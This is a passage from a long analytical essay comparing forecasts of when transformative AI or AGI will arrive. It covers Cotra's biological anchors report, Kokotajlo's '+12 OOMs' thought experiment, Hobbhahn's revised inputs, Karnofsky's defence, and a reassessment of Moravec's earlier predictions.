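| Late | 5% | 15% | 50% | 30% | in the 2040s | 1.65 bits |
| Early | 25% | 30% | 25% | 20% | in the 2030s | 1.99 bits |
| Even | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | end of 2039 | 2.00 bits |

The early forecast has more entropy than the late one, which is the opposite of what Humbali assumes. The late forecast has less because the late forecaster is fairly confident that AGI won't arrive before 2040. If the late forecaster followed Humbali's advice all the way to the even forecast, their median would move earlier.

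One commenter made the same point about Cotra's actual forecast. She gives the next few years a low probability, so spreading some of the probability from around 2050 over those years would make the median earlier and increase the entropy.

Humbali's argument sounds plausible because it works for some distributions. Suppose two people each think that AGI has a constant chance of arriving every year, but one has a median wait of 15 years and the other 30. The second person's forecast has almost exactly one bit more entropy, because it is the same curve stretched to twice the length. But doubt about a forecast can also add probability to the early years, rather than stretching the whole curve.

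Yudkowsky himself replies that the argument proves too much. He imagines somebody who reasons that humans have existed for 50,000 years without building AGI, and therefore puts the median another 50,000 years away. This forecast has far more entropy than Cotra's, but it gives AGI only about a 1% chance of arriving in the next thousand years. Humbali admits that this would be overconfident. He then suggests that a forecast with a median about thirty years away, spread over the next century, is as uncertain as anyone could realistically be, which replaces entropy with his own forecast as the standard of humility.

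David Dalrymple, a researcher who analysed the exchange, found a more basic problem. Entropy depends on a choice of base weights, which fix how much each outcome counts before anyone makes a forecast. With base weights bᵢ, the formula becomes

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂(pᵢ / bᵢ)

The ordinary version gives every outcome a weight of one. This makes sense for a shuffled pack of cards, because swapping the labels on two cards makes no real difference. But the order of years matters, so a forecast with the years reversed would describe a very different situation.

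The table's division of time is also arbitrary. If the table treated 2040 to 2059 as a single period, the most even forecast would put a third of the probability in each period, and its median would move from the end of 2039 to the middle of the 2030s. With no final date, there is no maximum-entropy forecast, because the forecaster can always spread the probability more thinly. So a forecaster has to decide how to weight the years before following the instruction to "move towards maximum entropy".

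If the base weights are somebody's prior (the probabilities they held before considering the evidence), the formula reaches its maximum when the forecast equals that prior. This fits the answer that several commenters gave to Humbali. Adele Lopez pointed out that a probability distribution already includes the forecaster's uncertainty, so merely being reminded that they might be wrong shouldn't change it. If they discover that part of their reasoning was wrong, they should undo its effect and return towards their prior, which might be earlier or later than their current forecast and might also be more confident. For example, someone who watches a video of a phone apparently falling upwards will become much less sure about gravity, but will become sure again on learning that they watched it upside down.

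A forecaster may also be wrong because they haven't thought of the right possibility. Then it helps to ask what the missing possibilities have in common. Yudkowsky tries to do this with his ratchet. He can't name the methods of 2040, but he expects them to need less compute than today's. The missing possibilities also include unnoticed obstacles, which would delay AGI. To predict the overall direction of the error, he would have to show that unexpected reductions in compute are likely to outweigh unexpected obstacles, and he doesn't make that argument in the dialogue.

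But Humbali hasn't shown that the obstacles will outweigh the savings either. He falls back on telling Yudkowsky to defer to his peers, which raises the separate question of whose opinions count as evidence. Readers who distrust Yudkowsky's private model should return to whatever they believed before they heard about it, which will be a date around 2050 only if they already had another reason to expect it.

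## Kokotajlo and Hobbhahn: earlier dates from the same model

Daniel Kokotajlo also expected AI sooner than Cotra did, but he put his reasons into her model, where readers can check them. He spent months with her report, changing the settings in its spreadsheet to see which ones moved the date. Many barely moved it. For example, if the price of computation kept falling at its historical pace, instead of more slowly as Cotra assumed, her median would move only from about 2050 to about 2045.

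The setting that mattered most was the computation needed with 2020 methods. In *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute* (2021), Kokotajlo turned this disagreement into a question that people could answer without having read Cotra's report. (An OOM is an order of magnitude.)

### A trillion times more computation

Kokotajlo imagines that in 2016 every computer becomes 10¹² times faster, with memory and bandwidth to match. Researchers have the same ideas as they did in reality, but a project that used 10²³ FLOP, such as AlphaStar or GPT-3, can now use 10³⁵. He asks how likely it is that somebody builds TAI by the end of 2020, and sketches five projects they might try:

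- OmegaStar is AlphaStar enlarged ten million times, to about the size of a human brain. It learns to play the 30,000 games in the Steam store's library, and to predict text, images and video.
- Amp(GPT-7) begins with a language model almost six orders of magnitude larger than GPT-3. Many copies divide up tasks like clerks in a bureaucracy, and an evolutionary search picks out the arrangements that work best.
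- Crystal Nights evolves intelligent creatures in a simulated world.
- Skunkworks runs engineering simulations in a million times more detail, and improves each design by trying 1,000 variants in each of 1,000 generations.
- Neuromorph simulates a scanned brain, fills the gaps in the scan with biologically plausible guesses, and searches through 100,000 generations of 100,000 variants.

Crystal Nights has to use a million times less compute than Cotra's evolution anchor. Kokotajlo thinks this is feasible because evolution wasn't directed toward intelligence. The designers could start with large-brained land animals instead of worms, which might reduce the compute by one or two orders of magnitude. They could let the creatures have big brains without using extra energy, raise the mutation rate, and stop wasteful contests such as the one that gave deer their antlers. They could also breed directly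 for intelligence, for instance by scattering machines around the world that dispense food to any creature that solves a puzzle.

Kokotajlo put the chance of TAI at 90%, and said it would be 99% if he did not allow for other people's opinions or possibilities he had missed. He estimated Cotra's answer at about 50% by measuring her published chart with a ruler and finding that half the probability lay below 10³⁵ FLOP.

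He was impressed that five separate research programmes all seemed likely to work. If each had an even chance, all five would fail only 3% of the time, but only if their failures were independent, which they aren't. OmegaStar and Amp(GPT-7) both need neural networks to keep improving as they grow, and Kokotajlo suggests using OmegaStar to run the design work in Skunkworks. All five also need engineers to get an unfamiliar system working within a few years.

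### Would the five projects work?

One reviewer on the forum liked the question but thought the answers described each project's inputs rather than its results. Skunkworks, for example, amounts to observing that more computation would be useful for engineering simulations. The reviewer also pointed out that somebody could have tried a small version of Amp(GPT-7) with GPT-3's budget. That version would have involved thousands of trials, which also sounds like a lot, so the large numbers in the full version don't show what it could do.

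Adam Shimi, Joe Collman and Jérémy Perret, in *Review of "Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute"* (2021), had a similar complaint. They found the post's scenarios worrying and broadly agreed that these should move the forecast earlier, but they asked why GPT-7 would be enough, rather than GPT-8 or GPT-9. GPT-3 had made great progress on some tasks and little on others, and the post doesn't explain why a larger model would improve at the ones that matter.

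Kokotajlo accepted that he hadn't argued this properly. His unwritten argument was that performance had improved steadily with scale and that larger models had begun to learn new tasks from a few examples. He expected both trends to continue. He kept the sketches short partly for lack of time and partly because he was uneasy about publishing designs for AGI. He could have made much the same point with six extra orders of magnitude, but chose twelve to stay further from anything anyone could soon build.

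The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah tested Neuromorph against a much smaller brain, that of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. He estimated that simulating 100 generations of 100 worms for a day each would take 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, or about $3 of computation, yet as far as he knew nobody had produced a simulated worm as impressive as a real one. Kokotajlo replied that worms may be unusually hard to copy for their size, because their genes can specify each neuron individually, whereas humans have far too many neurons for that. He still became less confident in Neuromorph, which he already considered the weakest of the five.

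Shah's underlying objection was that any such project has many details, some of them extremely difficult, and that people find out which ones only by trying. He had similar doubts about the other four projects. His objection is a good reason to distrust an answer of 99%, but it doesn't show how much computation the difficulties would add.

Kokotajlo later lowered his answer from 90% to 80% after working through the ways that twelve orders of magnitude might not be enough:

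- Neural networks might stop improving with scale. This would probably sink Amp(GPT-7) and perhaps OmegaStar, but not the other three, so on its own it left him at about 95%.
- Transformative tasks might really require training with very slow feedback, as in Cotra's long-horizon anchor. He gave this 10%, because it would have to hold for evolved creatures and bureaucracies of language models as well as for ordinary training.
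- Something else might go wrong, such as a shortage of data. He gave this 5%.

Some people told him that 80% seemed right but that they would lower it to 50% because projects usually turn out harder than they look. He refused to do the same because he thought the wish to sound respectable biased people at least as strongly in the other direction.

Most of the disagreement with Cotra is about slow feedback. She put 35% of her probability on the long-horizon anchor, the evolution anchor and requirements beyond evolution, all of which centre well above 10³⁵ FLOP. An answer of 80% for requirements up to that level leaves only 20% for anything higher.

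### How the answer moves the date

This hypothetical matters to a forecast even though nobody expected to have 10³⁵ FLOP soon. If twelve extra orders of magnitude of compute are more likely to be enough, then some smaller number is usually more likely to be enough too.

A toy calculation shows the size of the effect. Suppose a forecaster gives probability *p* to the requirement lying within twelve orders of magnitude above GPT-3's training computation, and spreads it evenly over that range. As long as *p* is at least 50%, the median requirement is

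median = 12 × 0.5 / p

orders of magnitude above GPT-3. Suppose also that effective compute grows 3.6 times a year, so that each order of magnitude takes about 1.8 years. The last row of the table starts from the 50% forecast and puts all the extra probability between +9 and +12.

| Toy forecast | Chance that +6 is enough | Median requirement | Years to reach it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% by +12, spread evenly | 25% | +12 | 21.6 |
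| 80% by +12, spread evenly | 40% | +7.5 | 13.5 |
| 90% by +12, spread evenly | 45% | +6.7 | 12.0 |
| 80% by +12, extra 30 points above +9 | 25% | +9.9 | 17.8 |

Moving from 50% to 80% brings the toy date forward by about eight years. Kokotajlo got a similar result from Cotra's actual distribution. Raising the probability she put below 10³⁵ from 50% to 80%, while keeping the shape of the curve there, multiplies every probability in that range by 1.6, so the new median falls where her cumulative probability was about 31%. In her spreadsheet that is shortly after 2040, about ten years before her median. He called this conservative because the new curve drops abruptly at 10³⁵, and smoothing out the drop would move more probability to lower requirements.

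### Twelve orders of magnitude or six?

Shimi and his fellow reviewers thought the post needed to show that computers could soon become a trillion times more powerful. They noted that forecasts of such growth relied on new kinds of hardware, and that bandwidth improves more slowly than computation. Kokotajlo answered that he didn't expect that much growth either. He was using the hypothetical to work out how likely TAI was within the next six orders of magnitude of computing power.

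Shimi conceded that he had misread the post, but he still asked why showing how to build something for 10¹² dollars should make anyone more confident that it can be built for 10⁶. Kokotajlo compared the problem to guessing how much steel a local bridge will need. Someone who learns that the longest bridge in the world took 450,000 tons can rule out larger amounts, and should then raise the probability of every smaller amount in proportion to what it was before, instead of concentrating the increase just below the limit.

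Another commenter showed with two coin tosses that this rule can fail. You score one point if the first coin lands heads. If it lands tails, you score two points if the second coin lands heads and three if it lands tails. The chances of one, two and three points are 50%, 25% and 25%. If you see only that the second coin landed heads, three points become impossible. The chance of one point stays at 50%, because it depends on the first coin, so the lost 25% all goes to two points.

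Something similar could be true of AI. Perhaps TAI will need fewer than six extra orders of magnitude only if researchers find an unexpectedly powerful combination of methods. Kokotajlo's projects mostly enlarge existing methods, so they would be evidence about a different possibility. In the last row of the table, which represents this case, the median still moves about four years earlier, but the chance that six orders are enough doesn't change.

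Kokotajlo replied that such a forecast would have an implausible shape. Anyone with 80% by +12 but less than 20% by +6 must put over 60% on the six orders of magnitude in between and only 20% on everything above them. They must then think +11 is much more likely than +13, which seems overconfident given how little anyone knows. Shimi thought a steep drop could make sense, because if twelve orders of magnitude weren't enough, something would have to be fundamentally wrong with the approach, and a thirteenth probably wouldn't fix it.

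Shimi explains why the probability might fall after +12, but not why it should be concentrated just below +12. Kokotajlo chose +12 for the hypothetical and thought +10 would have worked almost as well. At +6, Crystal Nights would have to be 10¹² times as efficient as evolution. The case for TAI within six orders of magnitude therefore depends mainly on what larger neural networks can do, and the thought experiment adds little to the direct evidence on that question.

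Joe Carlsmith, who wrote Open Philanthropy's report on the brain's computation, gave a 25% chance that six extra orders of magnitude of training computation would be enough for AI that can plan and act strategically, and a 65% chance that twelve would. He asked why people in earlier decades couldn't have used the same argument to predict AI soon. Kokotajlo said that people in 2010 had no scaling trends to extrapolate, and would have expected training computation to grow by only one or two orders of magnitude a decade. He expected much faster growth in the 2020s, and thought that if six extra orders were enough, TAI would arrive by 2030. Carlsmith put the chance of such AI by 2030 at 20%, while Kokotajlo put it at 50%.

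### Hobbhahn's inputs

Marius Hobbhahn, in *Disagreement with bio anchors that lead to shorter timelines* (2022), changed several of Cotra's inputs. He said he had listed his disagreements before finding out whether they moved the date earlier or later. One of them, a slower fall in the price of computation, moves it later. The table compares Cotra's inputs with his best guess, an aggressive version, and a personal view that includes considerations from outside the model.

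| | Cotra | Best guess | Aggressive | Personal view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Years for algorithms to double in efficiency | 2–3.5 | 1.3–1.6 | 1–1.3 | 1.3–1.6 |
| Years for the price of computation to halve | 2.5 | 2.8 | 2.5 | 3 |
| Model's computation relative to the brain's | 10 times | 0.3 times | 0.1 times | 0.6 times |
| Weight on lifetime anchor | 5% | 10% | 16% | 10% |
| Weight on short horizon | 20% | 24% | 40% | 30% |
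| Weight on medium horizon | 30% | 35% | 20% | 31% |
| Weight on long horizon | 15% | 17% | 10% | 13% |
| Weight on genome anchor | 10% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Weight on evolution anchor | 10% | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| Median date | 2052 | 2036 | 2032 | 2041 |

Model size probably matters most in his best guess. His figure is about 30 times lower than Cotra's. In her formula, a smaller model also has fewer parameters and needs fewer training examples, so the training requirement for the neural-network anchors falls by a factor of about 500. His faster algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by only about 40 between 2020 and 2036, taking the middle of each range.

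The earlier date therefore depends heavily on whether AI researchers can already match the brain's efficiency, and Yudkowsky thinks that kind of question can't be answered from biology.

Hobbhahn also objected that the model treats the rates of hardware and algorithmic progress as fixed numbers, and would have preferred probability distributions that change over time. Even the two ends of his own range for the doubling time of algorithmic efficiency, 1.3 and 1.6 years, differ by a factor of seven in effective compute after 20 years. A model that uses a single value therefore gives too narrow a forecast, even if its distribution for the compute requirement is wide.

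He tried to correct for this in his personal view, which puts the median at 2041 instead of 2036. He chose the later date partly to allow for wars, pandemics and economic disruption, which would mostly slow AI down. By December 2023 he had dropped this view and put his median for AGI at 2030 or earlier, though he was still unsure when AI would transform the economy.

### Keeping the model or rejecting it

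Kokotajlo called Cotra's report the best writing on timelines he knew of, and said his own forecast matched hers with some exceptions. He also thought that people who had forecast AI from the size of the human brain were looking "surprisingly right", though it was too early to be sure. Yudkowsky's *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* treats the same forecasts as a mistake that people keep repeating. Hobbhahn, less committed than Kokotajlo, wasn't sure how much weight the method deserved and addressed his revisions to readers who already relied on it.

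If Yudkowsky is right that the brain is no guide to how much computation is needed, Hobbhahn's revised model size and anchor weights are no better than Cotra's. Kokotajlo's argument depends less on biology, since someone who rejects every anchor can still ask what researchers could build with 10³⁵ FLOP. But the argument requires a probable upper limit on the computation needed with 2020 knowledge, a quantity Yudkowsky says we know almost nothing about.

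AGI may need an idea nobody had in 2020. Kokotajlo's answer is Crystal Nights, which uses computation to search for the missing idea. This works only if he is right that a simulation can find the idea with a millionth of the computation evolution used.

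## Open Philanthropy's defence: a rough bound with a cautious adjustment

In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Holden Karnofsky argues that Cotra could base a forecast on 2020 methods without knowing which idea would lead to the first AGI, even if nobody had thought of it yet. He thinks Yudkowsky attacked her for assuming that engineers will build TAI with today's deep learning, which she never did. She estimated when one very expensive route would become affordable, and somebody may find a cheaper one first.

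### One route among several

Let T₁ be the year in which somebody can afford to train Cotra's enormous network, and let T₂, T₃ and so on be the years in which other routes open up. If her route works, and somebody takes it as soon as they can afford it, TAI arrives in year

T = min(T₁, T₂, T₃, …) ≤ T₁

and therefore, for any year *y*,

Pr(T ≤ y) ≥ Pr(T₁ ≤ y)

Routes other than Cotra's can only bring the date forward. They might include a new kind of AI, or several narrower technologies that together transform the economy. By this reasoning, Cotra's date is an upper bound, though a soft one because her route might fail.

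In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, an essay published shortly before the reply, Karnofsky accepts most of the weaknesses people had pointed out to him. He doesn't expect anyone to take the expensive route. He expects narrow systems to earn money, which will attract funding and generate data for broader systems, until some combination of them automates enough science to be transformative.

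Cotra made the same argument in her report. She wrote that if her assumptions held, her probabilities "should be underestimates". Some of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers were fairly confident that her probabilities were low-end estimates, partly because they gave more weight than she did to the anchors that required less compute. But Cotra treated the output as "a rough central estimate" because she had also found distortions that made her probabilities too high, and she thought it unclear which effect was larger.

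She thought the model probably overstated the chance of TAI by 2025, since a company that could afford the computation might still lack the data or the time to test the system. It probably understated the chance by 2075, because researchers would have had decades to find an entirely different path. Her median of about 2050 falls between those dates, where the direction of the error is hardest to judge.

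Cotra didn't calculate the net effect. She admitted to "mentally running together a large cloud of heterogeneous considerations" that a more transparent analysis would separate. Readers therefore have to trust her judgement about where the centre should be, though this requires much less trust than Yudkowsky's private model does.

### Does the expensive route work?

Yudkowsky rejects even the soft bound, because he doubts that a much larger GPT would ever become an AGI. Karnofsky agrees that the exact GPT architecture probably wouldn't be enough, but he thinks something fairly close to it is a strong contender, especially if researchers have decades to improve it. He also found it odd to be confident that a different paradigm would dominate by 2040, because deep learning had produced most AI breakthroughs for nearly ten years.

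Their disagreement affects how much the bound is worth. If the expensive route works with probability *w*, independently of when it becomes affordable, the guarantee weakens to

Pr(T ≤ y) ≥ w × Pr(T₁ ≤ y)

If *w* is 80%, Cotra's 50% chance by 2052 guarantees only 40%, and other routes must add ten percentage points to bring the total back to 50%. (She had already allowed for some of this doubt by giving a 10% probability to requirements beyond the evolution anchor.) Her median is too late only if another route is more likely to arrive first than hers is to fail. Yudkowsky thinks both are likely, so he learns very little from the calculation.

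Karnofsky thought another objection was stronger than the ones Yudkowsky concentrated on. A commenter who had built tests for language models pointed out that computation might not be the limiting factor. GPT-3 learnt by predicting the next word, and the internet supplied plenty of text for this. Nobody knew what data or training environment would teach a model to do harder work, or whether ordinary text contained enough information. Cotra had noted that her probabilities should be somewhat lower for this reason, but she hadn't modelled it.

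Kokotajlo answered that money can usually buy data. A company spending $10 billion on computation for one training run could spend another $1 billion to employ 2,000 professionals for five years, at $100,000 a year each, to collect data and build training environments. The commenter suspected a selection effect, because people had successfully bought data for the tasks where it was easy to create.

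Karnofsky mostly agreed with the commenter and said the report would have been much stronger with more on the subject, but he kept his dates. He expected companies to turn to data once computation was plentiful, and thought several decades was a long time for them to work on it. They could, for example, record researchers at work or have AI systems learn by competing with one another. These are reasonable grounds for hope, but they aren't part of Cotra's model. The computation estimate bounds the date only if somebody solves the data problem by the time the training run is affordable.

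### The adjustment toward later dates

Karnofsky's median for TAI was about 2060, roughly ten years later than Cotra's. He explained that both had moved their dates later than the report alone would suggest, he more than Cotra, because such a dramatic claim carries a burden of proof. His essay gives his probabilities and the range of disagreement he could sympathise with.

| TAI by | Karnofsky's probability | Range he found understandable |
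|---|---|---|
| 2036 | at least 10% | 10% to 50% |
| 2060 | 50% | 25% to 75% |
| 2100 | about two in three | one in three to 90% |

The essay also shows how large the adjustment is. Karnofsky would be "at least mildly surprised" if TAI hadn't arrived by 2060. On most topics he would translate that into a probability of 60–65%, but here he lowered it to 50%. If his unadjusted probability rose in a straight line from 10% in 2036 to 60–65% in 2060, it would pass 50% between 2053 and 2055. On this crude calculation, the burden of proof accounts for five to seven years of delay and most of the gap between his median and Cotra's. The effect could be larger, since his figure for 2036 is a minimum and may include some caution too.

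A forecaster should start from a low prior if transformative events have been rare, and Karnofsky cites their rarity elsewhere in the discussion. Lowering 60–65% to 50% is a modest adjustment that cuts the odds by between a third and a half. If the 60–65% reflects only Cotra's report, combining it with a sceptical prior is good practice. But a feeling of surprise usually draws on everything a person believes, including how outlandish the event seems. If Karnofsky's did, the 60–65% already includes the prior, and he has counted it twice.

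One commenter on his reply thought that in a forecast it may be fair to ask people who predict early AGI for more evidence, but that in deciding what to do, the burden of proof should perhaps fall on those who want to wait. The commenter reasoned that people who expect AGI in a generation can easily put off preparing until it is too late, whereas people who prepare too early are likely to be in a better position whenever it comes.

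Karnofsky agreed. He said he often acted as though AGI were only 10 to 15 years away, partly because he thought his work would make the most difference if that were true. This is a sensible way to plan, and it doesn't require him to believe that AGI will probably come so soon. But it makes the published median a poor guide to Open Philanthropy's priorities, and readers who planned around 2060 would have been less cautious than he was.

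### What would meet the burden

Kokotajlo disputed where Karnofsky had placed the burden of proof. Karnofsky had written that every case for TAI by 2036 required several uncertain conditions to hold together. Kokotajlo replied that the case against early danger required just as many. The danger he meant was a point of no return, after which people could no longer prevent an AI disaster, and he thought AI might bring it about without first transforming the economy. He argued that ruling this out by 2036 meant assuming that every dangerous task needs training with slow feedback, that no model will learn such a task by generalising from easier ones, that nobody will find a way to split it into easy steps, and that no more efficient method will appear.

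Karnofsky objected that people could also have listed many possible paths to AGI in 1970 or 1990. Kokotajlo thought several paths had since become plausible, whereas fifteen years earlier a forecaster could only have hoped for an unprecedented breakthrough. Both were partly right. A long list of paths is weak evidence if each path is very unlikely or if they would all fail for the same reason. But a forecaster who dismisses the list because earlier lists failed needs some way to notice when paths become more plausible.

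To his credit, Karnofsky described what would change his mind. Any of these observations, he thought, should bring his forecast down to around 15 years or less:

- impressive training runs that succeed even though the model receives its key rewards only after 100,000 or more steps
- success on so many tasks without such delayed rewards that he could no longer name an important task likely to need more computation
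- companies carrying out training runs that could, in theory, produce an AGI
- working demonstrations, however expensive and unreliable, of nearly every task a transformative AI would have to perform
- digital assistants that handle multi-step jobs about as well as human assistants, and are improving fast enough to suggest that they will soon do the work of top scientists

With this list, evidence can meet the burden of proof. But most of the items leave room for judgement, and a cautious forecaster could keep finding important tasks that nobody has demonstrated yet.

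### Why computation gets the most attention

Karnofsky defended the report as a tool for thinking about dates. Carl Shulman gives a more positive reason for building a forecast around computation. He thinks hardware has driven more of AI's progress than research labour has, and his evidence includes experiments that ran old and new programs on old and new hardware. He would ideally model labour and time too, but he gives computation "pride of place".

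Shulman thought that even a rough account of computation narrows the possibilities. The total computation performed by evolution rules out extremely high estimates of what AGI requires, such as those of the economist Robin Hanson. Very low estimates are doubtful too, because a system smaller than an insect's brain is unlikely to be AGI. Between those limits, Shulman would spread his probability fairly evenly across the orders of magnitude. Rapidly growing investment was about to carry the field through many of them, so he assigned a large share of the probability to the next decade or so. If growth in computing then slowed, the chance of AGI in each later year would fall.

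Cotra's own limits show roughly what this implies. Spreading 90% of the probability evenly between 10²³ and 10⁴¹ FLOP puts 5% on each of the 18 orders of magnitude and gives a median requirement of 10³³ FLOP. On her assumptions about prices, spending and algorithms, a project could afford that much effective compute in about 2040. The cumulative chance would be about 40% by 2035, 57% by 2045 and 75% by 2060. It would rise by an average of nearly three percentage points a year before 2035, but by little more than one a year after 2045, when spending has reached its ceiling.

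An even spread therefore gives a date about ten years earlier than Cotra's, using most of the same numbers. That date depends heavily on where the upper limit lies. One participant in the discussion of Karnofsky's reply noted that if the limit were 40 orders of magnitude away instead of 20, each order would get 2.5% instead of 5%. Another objected that the total computation evolution used limits only a brute-force search that copies evolution, and doesn't rule out that large neural networks will stop improving long before they become AGIs. The objection is right that the evolution anchor supports an even spread only if one assumes researchers would find *some* way to use computation at least as well as evolution did, but Karnofsky thinks there is good reason to believe they would.

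### Whom the report should move

Karnofsky conceded that if people expect AI soon for reasons unrelated to biology, the report gives them no positive reason to change their minds. His case against them would rest mostly on "a lack of strong affirmative arguments plus a nontrivial burden of proof". Yudkowsky is one of these people, so on Karnofsky's account, Yudkowsky was right not to let the report move his dates towards 2050.

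Karnofsky intended the report for people whose instinct was that TAI was nowhere close and could be ignored. David Dalrymple also thought it was useful for this purpose. He argued that many well-read people treat the brain's computation, or evolution's, as a minimum that AI must reach, and imagine that this will take until 2100 or later. Well-researched estimates could persuade them that even that much computation might become affordable much sooner. Another commenter thought Dalrymple was underselling the estimates, since anyone who didn't know whether to expect AGI in one year or in 10,000 should learn a great deal from them.

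Karnofsky said the report made his own dates later, because it persuaded him that some biological arguments for early AI were weaker than he had thought. But he also knew several people whose medians were 15 years away or less after they interpreted the analysis for themselves. These different conclusions fit his description of the report as a tool, but they also mean that the published median reflects Cotra's choice of weights as much as the method.

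### The median as a forecast

Most readers don't choose their own weights. When Shulman praised the model for allowing many different views about software, someone replied that people could build their own version, but most would just look at the default median. Astral Codex Ten introduced the 169-page report to a wide audience by giving the probabilities it "finds" for 2031, 2052 and 2100, and noted that the report was likely to affect millions of dollars in funding.

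Karnofsky sometimes used the work more cautiously. In an email to the economist Tyler Cowen, which he defends in *Replies to Ancient Tweets*, he wrote that one could run the analysis in many ways and "they all point to transformative AI this century". This claim puts a bound on the date, and it holds under large changes to the inputs, since even Cotra's conservative settings give a median of 2090.

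Yudkowsky thinks the later dates did practical harm. In *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* (2025), he wrote that he believed Open Philanthropy and its allies had let badly founded timelines control their funding and had promoted them in public at the expense of saner views, and he invited others to check this belief. A defender of the organisation recalls that it saw a real chance of AGI within two decades and put a lot of effort into preparing for it when almost nobody else did. These accounts could both be partly true, because an organisation can prepare for early AGI while being publicly associated with a later median forecast.

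Karnofsky's defence works best for a statement such as "at least a 50% chance by the 2050s, if this route works". Cotra went further by calling her result a central estimate of when TAI would arrive, and her own all-things-considered median was roughly the same. Readers were therefore right to take 2050 as her forecast, and Yudkowsky was entitled to criticise it as one.

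## Do earlier forecasts discredit this one?

Yudkowsky calls forecasting AI from biology "the trick that never works", arguing that people have tried it before and always failed. If he is right, readers could discount Cotra's median without studying her anchors. He admits that earlier failures justify only "defeasible skepticism", since a later forecaster may have corrected the one mistake that ruined the earlier attempts. But he thinks each later forecaster has corrected the wrong mistake.

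### Three earlier forecasts

*Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* presents three predecessors:

- Hans Moravec estimated in 1988 that a brain performs 10 trillion (10¹³) operations per second, and worked out when computers would match it.
- The inventor Ray Kurzweil put the figure at 2 × 10¹⁶ in 2001. By Yudkowsky's account, he expected a $1,000 computer to reach it in 2023. By 2049, the same money would buy ten billion times a brain's computation, and by 2059 that computer would cost one cent.
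- An unnamed person on the internet made the 2006 estimate of 10⁴³ operations for evolving the human brain.

Yudkowsky heard Kurzweil give his forecast at a talk in about 2004. He asked why hardware would keep improving at only the old pace for decades after human-equivalent AI arrived, when AIs thinking thousands of times faster than people could work on chip design. Kurzweil answered that the AIs' research was what would keep the trend going. Yudkowsky found this absurd, but his objection concerns the years after AGI and doesn't affect the 2023 date.

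Yudkowsky's comparison between Moravec and Cotra is more useful. The OpenPhil character says Moravec obviously underestimated the requirement, because he counted the computation for running a brain and left out the much larger amount for training one. Yudkowsky replies that nobody could have found this obvious in 1988, when programmers wrote a chess program and ran it, and neural networks with more than about three layers didn't train properly. In 1999 he expected an AGI to learn while thinking, without a separate training phase. On this account, Moravec's estimate was wrong because the field later changed its methods, and another change could make Cotra's wrong too.

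However, three forecasts are a small sample, and two of them hadn't clearly failed when Yudkowsky published in December 2021. Kurzweil's date was still more than a year away, and it was a date for cheap hardware. The person who counted evolution's operations had said that AGI wasn't coming soon, and fifteen years later it hadn't come. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, Karnofsky also suspects that this person meant the number as a soft upper bound. The argument from past forecasts therefore depends mostly on Moravec's.

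### What Moravec predicted

In the dialogue, Moravec expects supercomputers to match the brain by about 2010, and strong AI to follow around the same time. Yudkowsky says Moravec "just about nailed" the hardware, which Yudkowsky dates to 2008. *Robot Predictions Evolution* (Moravec, 2004) dates it even earlier. Several supercomputers had passed 10 trillion operations per second by the early 2000s, including one that Virginia Tech built from 1,100 Macintosh computers for about $6 million.

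Several commenters on *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* thought Yudkowsky had Moravec's date for AI wrong. Christiano quoted a passage in which Moravec expects a $10 million supercomputer to match the brain before 2010 and a $1,000 personal computer to match it by 2030. Christiano took this to mean that AI would transform the world sometime between those years, with wide error bars. Cannell pointed to an earlier comment that cites page 68 of Moravec's book *Mind Children* for "Human equivalence in 40 years", meaning intelligent machines by 2028 as well as the hardware to run them. Kokotajlo then skimmed the book and found predictions of brain-level personal computers in 40 years and machines that surpass people in every important way within 50, but no earlier date for AI.

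The essayist gwern argued that Moravec treated cheap hardware as a prerequisite for starting serious research and didn't commit himself to how long that research would take. Yudkowsky answered that Moravec may have revised his argument between 1988 and 1998, as he watched his first forecast grow less likely.

Moravec did revise his estimates, and his 2004 account lists the changes:

| Time of estimate | Operations per second | Machine | Date |
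|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10¹² | A million linked microprocessors, built by a project on the scale of Apollo | In about 10 years |
| Late 1970s | 10¹² | A supercomputer, with as much effort as the weapons laboratories spent | In about 20 years |
| Mid-1980s, for *Mind Children* | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer | About 2020 or 2030 |
| 1990s, for his later book *Robot* | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 computer | About 2030 |

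The third row shows why he didn't expect AI in 2010. AI researchers had worked for decades with computers that ran about a million operations per second, and by the mid-1980s he had given up hope that anyone would build them a supercomputer. He therefore based his date on when a robotics laboratory could afford the hardware. He notes that when supercomputers passed his threshold, they were "not available for robotics work".

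The 1988 book itself contains the later dates, so they don't rest on Moravec's recollection alone, and Yudkowsky's suggestion that Moravec moved the forecast after 1988 can't account for them. Moravec's later statements are also fairly consistent with the book. In a 1995 interview, extracted by Elon University, he expects robots to do every job at least as well as people by around 2040, close to the book's date for machines that surpass us. In Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*, he again gives 2040 for a freely moving machine with human intellectual abilities.

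The table shows how early each reading of the 1988 forecast would be, for three possible dates of AGI.

| Reading of Moravec's forecast | AGI in 2030 | AGI in 2040 | AGI in 2060 |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2010 (Yudkowsky) | 20 years early | 30 years early | 50 years early |
| About 2020 (middle of Christiano's range) | 10 years early | 20 years early | 40 years early |
| 2028 (Cannell) | 2 years early | 12 years early | 32 years early |

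On Yudkowsky's reading, Moravec's forecast had failed long before Cotra wrote hers. On Cannell's reading, it is still open, and it will have been remarkably accurate for a forecast made four decades ahead if AGI arrives around 2030. If AGI takes until 2060, Moravec was far too early on any reading.

Moravec's shorter-term predictions had mixed results. He expected that by 2010, human-sized robots with abilities similar to a lizard's would vacuum, dust, deliver packages and take out the rubbish. Nobody was selling such a robot in 2010, which fits Yudkowsky's suspicion that matching an animal's computation isn't enough to match its abilities. But Moravec also reports that robots began to drive long distances in the 1990s, as the computers available to roboticists became a hundred times faster. This fits his argument in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that AI tends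 to improve at the same pace as the hardware available to researchers.

Christiano thought forecasts of this kind had done well relative to the alternatives. Moravec describes one alternative, held in the 1970s by his adviser John McCarthy, a founder of AI research. McCarthy thought existing computers were already fast enough and the field only needed theoretical breakthroughs. He may have been right about what is possible in principle, and Yudkowsky believes something similar about a home computer from 1995. But Moravec's view was a much better guide to how the field would progress, since researchers went on to use vastly more computation.

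### Platt's law

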